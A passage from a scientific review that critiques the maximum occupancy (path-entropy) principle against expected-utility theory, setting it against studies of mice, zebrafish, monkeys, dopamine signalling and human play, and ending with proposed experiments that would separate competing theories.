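- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth axiom concerns time. If the same first step $t$ precedes two histories, it multiplies the difference in their desirability by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that depends only on that step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences obey all five axioms exactly when there is a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ such that

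$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $u$ is the utility of a history and $t\cdot h$ is the history $h$ with $t$ placed in front of it. The agent then prefers whichever distribution has the higher expected utility.

Some reasonable goals break the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can't represent values that an agent is unable to compare or trade off. A goal may also depend on more than the current state and action, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that rewards based only on these can't express some tasks. For example, an agent might alternate between two rooms and have to make the same choice, left or right, in both. Ranking left-left above right-left requires a higher reward for left in the first room, but ranking right-right above left-right requires a higher reward for right there. No reward based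 only on room and action can do both, although adding the agent's previous choice to the state solves the problem.

### Strictly preferring to toss a coin

The maximum occupancy principle (MOP) violates the independence axiom. Suppose two doors lead to equally good rooms, A and B. The axiom implies that an even gamble between A and B is as good as an even gamble between B and B, which is the same as getting B. An expected-utility maximiser may therefore toss a coin to choose a door, but it never strictly prefers this to picking one directly. A MOP agent strictly prefers the coin toss, because choosing at random adds $0.693\alpha$ to its value.

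Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe the additivity of path entropy as a form of rationality, but an additive objective can still violate the independence axiom. This doesn't make the objective incoherent, because a defender could count the method of choosing as part of the outcome. Tossing a fair coin would then be a separate action with a fixed reward of $0.693\alpha$, and the agent would choose among methods deterministically, as expected-utility theory allows. But two animals that go through the same door could then have different outcomes because only one of them chose at random.

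The objection is also about how a rational agent should choose, and animals may not be rational in this sense. Even so, it means that anyone who claims animals value randomness has to argue for it. Random behaviour isn't enough evidence, since several ordinary explanations also lead to it.

The review also objects to reward maximisation using the example of Buridan's donkey, which starves because it is equally hungry and thirsty and stands midway between hay and water. This objection is weaker, because a reward-maximising donkey is indifferent between hay and water but prefers either to starving. It would need some way to break the tie, but that needn't be a desire for entropy.

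### Randomness as a by-product

One ordinary explanation is that precise choices take effort. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0.9, and the brain incurs an effort penalty of 0.1 times the KL divergence from an even default policy. The best compromise is to take the better action 73% of the time. Halving the penalty's weight raises this to 88%. At any one moment the agent looks like an entropy maximiser, but it would always take the better action if precision took no effort. It also has no reason to seek out places with more options, as the earlier comparison between the KL penalty and the entropy bonus showed.

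Policy compression is a related hypothesis in which the agent is penalised for the information its actions carry about its situation. Limited resources can make behaviour more repetitive under this hypothesis. If turning left is correct in four situations out of five, always turning left is correct 80% of the time, requires no information about the situation, and has zero action entropy. Moreno-Bote and colleagues treat limited memory and planning as constraints on an entropy-maximising agent, but these limits could also explain much of the behaviour without the entropy objective.

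A reward maximiser may also value flexibility. Suppose it will need either food or water tomorrow, with equal probability, and meeting that need is worth 1. A place with only water is then worth 0.5 on average, and a place with both is worth 1. The agent prefers the place with more options, even if it never chooses at random. A second well would add value only if the first might run dry.

Unpredictability can be useful too. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* found that mice favoured the shortest route to shelter but didn't always take it. The paper suggests that the cause could be imperfect learning, noise in the brain, continued exploration or an advantage in being hard to predict. If a prey animal varies its route to avoid capture, the variation serves survival, and the animal should stop varying its route when there is no predator to evade.

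### Mice that leave food to explore

Moreno-Bote and colleagues write that rats prefer exploring mazes to staying in a home cage with free food, but the study they cite used mice. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, connected a cage to a dark maze with 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends, and recorded each mouse for seven hours. Ten mice had food and water in the cage. Another ten were thirsty and could get water only at one dead end.

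The mice with no need to leave the cage still spent 44% of their time in the maze, compared with 47% for the thirsty ones. These figures exclude one mouse that hardly entered the maze. This is strong evidence that mice explore without an immediate external reward. It doesn't show that they prefer the maze to the cage, where they spent more than half their time.

The pattern of exploration is more informative. The mice needed about 83 visits to dead ends to find half of them, while a random walker would need about 139 and a perfect searcher 32. The mice were more efficient than a random walker because they were partly predictable. They preferred going forward to turning back and tended to alternate left and right turns. Rosenberg and colleagues reduced the uncertainty about a mouse's next choice at a junction from 1.10 nats to 0.86 with a model that used its recent path.

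A simple MOP model of this maze predicts different behaviour. The model takes the mouse's location as the state, counts only action entropy, and ignores the way back to the cage. The agent avoids dead ends because they offer one action, while junctions offer three. With a very long horizon, it turns back at the last junction before a dead end 71% of the time and spends 3.7% of its steps at dead ends, compared with 25% for a random walker. With any positive discount factor, it turns back at that junction more than a third of the time.

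The mice's preference for going forward could partly reflect the effort of turning round in a tunnel. Their alternating turns are harder to reconcile with the model. The maze is symmetrical, so the two turns lead to equally valuable futures, and a MOP agent would choose evenly between them regardless of its previous turn. Alternating lowers action entropy but helps the animal reach new places. The labyrinth study therefore fits a drive to survey the surroundings better than this version of path entropy.

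Animals may also explore in order to learn. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) used a reconfigurable labyrinth, and their modelling suggests that mice build a model of the maze before they find any reward. In *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance*, mice that explored more at first learned the best route sooner, and all 14 mice then settled on that route. The review describes collapse into repetitive behaviour as rare and usually a sign of a disorder, but these healthy mice narrowed their behaviour once they had a good solution. Late in the night, about 75% of the trips that Rosenberg's thirsty mice made to the water were perfect, yet the mice continued to explore the rest of the maze. The water port stayed empty for 90 seconds after each drink, so they missed little water by exploring.

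### Zebrafish that keep moving, and stop

The review next cites zebrafish, which it says move continuously even though every location is similarly rewarding and prey is nearby. *Whole-brain imaging of freely-moving zebrafish* describes larvae as swimming in bouts of 100 to 200 milliseconds, about once a second. Constant movement doesn't imply high entropy, since a fish that always repeated the same stroke would have an action entropy of zero. Real movements vary, but they also have structure. *Uncovering multiscale structure in the variability of larval zebrafish navigation*, which analyses recordings of 463 larvae, describes stereotyped sequences of bouts that last from seconds to minutes. Many explanations of why the fish move this way are consistent with these recordings.

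Larval zebrafish also stop swimming when swimming has no effect. In the laboratory, the experimenter holds the fish's head still and shows it a moving pattern that looks like backward drift. The fish tries to swim, but the pattern doesn't respond, and after a while the fish becomes passive. Later it tries again. Earlier experiments had traced the switch to passivity to neurons that signal failed attempts and to astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell, which accumulate these signals until they suppress swimming.

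Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, reproduced this behaviour with an intrinsic goal other than entropy. Their virtual fish first learns to swim in normal conditions and builds a model that predicts what it will sense after each movement. The program then freezes this model as a memory of how the world should respond. In the head-fixed condition, the fish learns a second model. If $\epsilon_t$ is the mismatch between the two predictions and $\hat\epsilon_t$ is its running average, the reward is

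$$r_t = |\hat\epsilon_t-\epsilon_t|.$$

The two models' predictions differ when the fish struggles and match when it rests. Either behaviour becomes unrewarding if it continues for long, because the average catches up, so the fish alternates between them. Fish trained with any of four other curiosity rewards ended up always active or always passive. The alternating model also matched recorded activity in neurons and astrocytes almost as closely as one real fish matched another, and more closely than a version driven by an entropy bonus did. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper, emphasises that the model was trained without neural or behavioural data.

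The designers built in much of the behaviour. In the first environment, they rewarded the fish for resting once it had regained its position. They chose the absolute value in the reward to encourage switching, and they added a penalty for effort, which Moreno-Bote's group would call an extrinsic reward. The entropy-bonus model also did not fully test MOP, because a full test would need suitable terminal states.

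Futile swimming is a problem for the simplest form of MOP, which rewards varied commands even if they have no effect. A modeller could add a limited energy store, so that useless effort brings starvation closer. The fish would then have a reason to rest, but a fish that only maximised survival would have the same reason.

### Monkeys that pay for information

The review also cites evidence that monkeys give up rewards for information with no associated reward. Its reference, *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task* (Blanchard and Hayden, 2015), is about how long four monkeys will wait for rewards, but the finding matches another study, *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes* (2015). In that study, thirsty monkeys chose between gambles for water, and some gambles came with an early signal of whether they had won. The signal couldn't change the result,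 but the monkeys accepted less water to see it, up to 25% less according to Innovations Report's *Curious Monkeys Share Our Thirst for Knowledge*.

This is good evidence that monkeys value information for its own sake, but path entropy doesn't explain it well. With $\beta = 0$, a MOP agent has no reason to give anything up for knowledge it can't use. With a positive $\beta$ and beliefs included in the state, it would value learning the result, just as it would value checking an uncertain food source. But it learns the result anyway when the water arrives or fails to arrive, so an early signal brings the same entropy forward without adding any. Path entropy also doesn't explain why the monkeys were more curious when the stakes were higher, since an even gamble has the same entropy whether the prize is a drop of water or a cupful.

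Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016), in *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, separated some of the possible motives by studying where monkeys looked. The monkeys sought to reduce uncertainty, but they also liked looking at signals of good news, and the mental effort of obtaining information mattered. Enjoyment of good news explains the effect of the stakes more naturally than entropy does.

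### Dopamine and variable movement in mice

The most direct link between a brain signal and behavioural entropy comes from *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues, 2023). They let mice wander in a dark, empty arena and measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region that helps assemble movements into sequences. A computer divided the behaviour into 37 common "syllables", such as turning or rearing up, which typically lasted 0.4 seconds.

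When a mouse released more dopamine during a syllable, it tended to use that syllable more over the next few minutes and to choose its movements less predictably for the next few seconds. To test for causation, the team used light to release a natural amount of dopamine whenever a mouse performed a syllable they had selected. This produced both effects, although only some of the mice learned to use the syllable more. After the stimulation ended, the sequences around that syllable became more predictable than before.

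Moreno-Bote and colleagues suggest that the dopamine may signal the surprise of the coming action, $-\ln\pi(a|s)$, which is the intrinsic reward in MOP. Some of the data fit this, since the bursts reflected how probable the next syllable was. But syllables with more dopamine were on average more common, and we would expect the opposite if dopamine signalled only surprise. Both findings can hold if common syllables often occur at unpredictable points in a sequence, as they did in these mice.

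Markowitz and colleagues interpret the experiment differently. Their best model of the sequences maximises dopamine as if it were reward, and each burst also makes the next choices briefly more random. In that model, variability is an effect of dopamine and not what the agent maximises. The researchers leave open whether the dopamine comes from a motor plan, an error in predicting actions, some other error signal or random fluctuations. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* also interprets the experiment as evidence for a teaching signal that reinforces behaviour. The experiment shows that dopamine can increase entropy, but not that the animal seeks entropy.

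### People playing without instructions

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, compared several candidate objectives directly. They let 26 children and 24 adults play Crafter, a game like Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without a score or a stated aim. Players can collect materials, build tools, eat, sleep and fight. For each player, the researchers calculated three quantities:

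- state-visitation entropy, from how often the player was in each state
- information gain, from how many new combinations of state and action the player tried
- empowerment, from how reliably the player's actions determined the next state

Players with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more of the game's achievements. Information gain did not have this relationship, perhaps because a player can score highly on it by trying many actions that do nothing. A MOP agent with $\beta = 0$ would also value such actions, so this result offers little support for action entropy.

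The correlation with state-visitation entropy arises partly from how the researchers defined states. A state included the player's inventory, so anyone who built a pickaxe automatically reached new states as well as earning an achievement. High entropy also doesn't reveal an agent's objective. In the study, a software agent trained on the game's achievements had about as much entropy as one trained to seek novelty, and both had more than an agent trained to maximise state entropy. Many of the people had played Minecraft before and may already have had its goals in mind. Among the ten children who talked enough for their speech to be analysed, those who mentioned goals more often also did much better ($\rho = 0.8$).

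Other experiments find that people favour variety in simpler choices. Seiler, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, report that entropy influences human choices when a task is dull. In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, 20 hungry people chose between lotteries offering different numbers of equally likely snacks. The paper presents its results as support for active inference, which also favours varied outcomes if a person likes all the snacks. MOP is therefore not the only theory that predicts a taste for uncertain outcomes.

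*Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation* examines something closer to action entropy. Participants varied how they used a limited capacity from trial to trial, which the study links to MOP. But it also suggests that varying strategies helps people gather information and adapt to change, in which case entropy would again be a means rather than the overarching objective.

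### A neural network that maximises its own variability

In 2024 Moreno-Bote's group extended the principle from behaviour to the brain. In *Controlled maximal variability along with reliable performance in recurrent neural networks*, Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote suggest that producing varied activity is a fundamental goal of the nervous system. Their evidence is a simulation called NeuroMOP, in which they test whether a network can pursue this goal while meeting strict requirements.

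The network has 100 model neurons with fixed random connections. A separate controller sets each of $M$ switches to +1 or −1, and a fixed matrix converts the settings into electrical currents for all the neurons. At every step, the controller predicts the network's next state $x'$ for each of the $2^M$ combinations of settings. It then chooses a combination with probability proportional to $e^{\gamma V(x')}$, where $V$ is the estimated future action entropy. A second network learns $V$ by reducing the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation.

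The designers impose a task by ending the episode when the network fails. In one version, the episode ends if overall activity gets too high. In another, it ends if the activity of two selected neurons leaves a region shaped like a symbol, so the activity "draws" the symbol by moving around inside it. The controller learned to vary the currents widely when the network was in a safe state and to restrict them near the boundary. This shows that high variability is compatible with reliable performance, which could help explain why skilled movements vary.

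The simulation doesn't show that brains have this objective. It wasn't compared with neural recordings, and a real animal can usually still act when one of its neurons leaves its usual range. Like other MOP agents, the controller is also equivalent to one with a KL penalty and a survival reward, here $M\ln 2$ per step. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote compared it with a network that received a survival reward and made a fixed share of its choices at random, the same weak baseline as in the group's behavioural simulations.

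### Predictions that would separate the theories

More recordings of varied behaviour won't settle the matter, because all the main theories allow it. Experiments would have to change something that only some of the theories treat as important. The predictions below assume that the animal is safe and well fed, and that it otherwise follows the simplest version of each theory:

| Change | MOP, β = 0 | Reward with costly precision | Information gain | Empowerment |
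|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add levers with identical effects | More visits to the levers | No change | Brief interest | No change |
| Allow more time for each choice | No change | Less random choices | No change | No change |
| Make all actions ineffective | Varied actions continue | Default behaviour | Interest fades | The animal leaves if it can |
| Keep the animal in a familiar place | Varied actions continue | Randomness only where little is at stake | Interest fades | The animal stays where it has most control |

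To separate entropy from survival, an experimenter could offer an animal two enclosures that are equally safe but differ in the number of things to do. An animal that cares only about survival should be indifferent. If it prefers the richer enclosure, survival alone doesn't explain the choice, but flexibility or information still might. To rule those out too, the extra options would have to be redundant and familiar.

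Identical levers meet this requirement and also allow a numerical test. Suppose an animal gives up some water to enter a compartment where all it can do is press one of $n$ levers. If it can press each lever in $k$ different ways, the choice is worth $\alpha\ln(kn)$ to a MOP agent. The experimenter doesn't know $k$, but $k$ cancels out when we compare compartments. Going from one lever to two should be worth exactly as much water as going from two to four, and going from one to four should be worth twice as much. An animal that merely liked having a spare lever would probably value the second far more than the third and fourth together.
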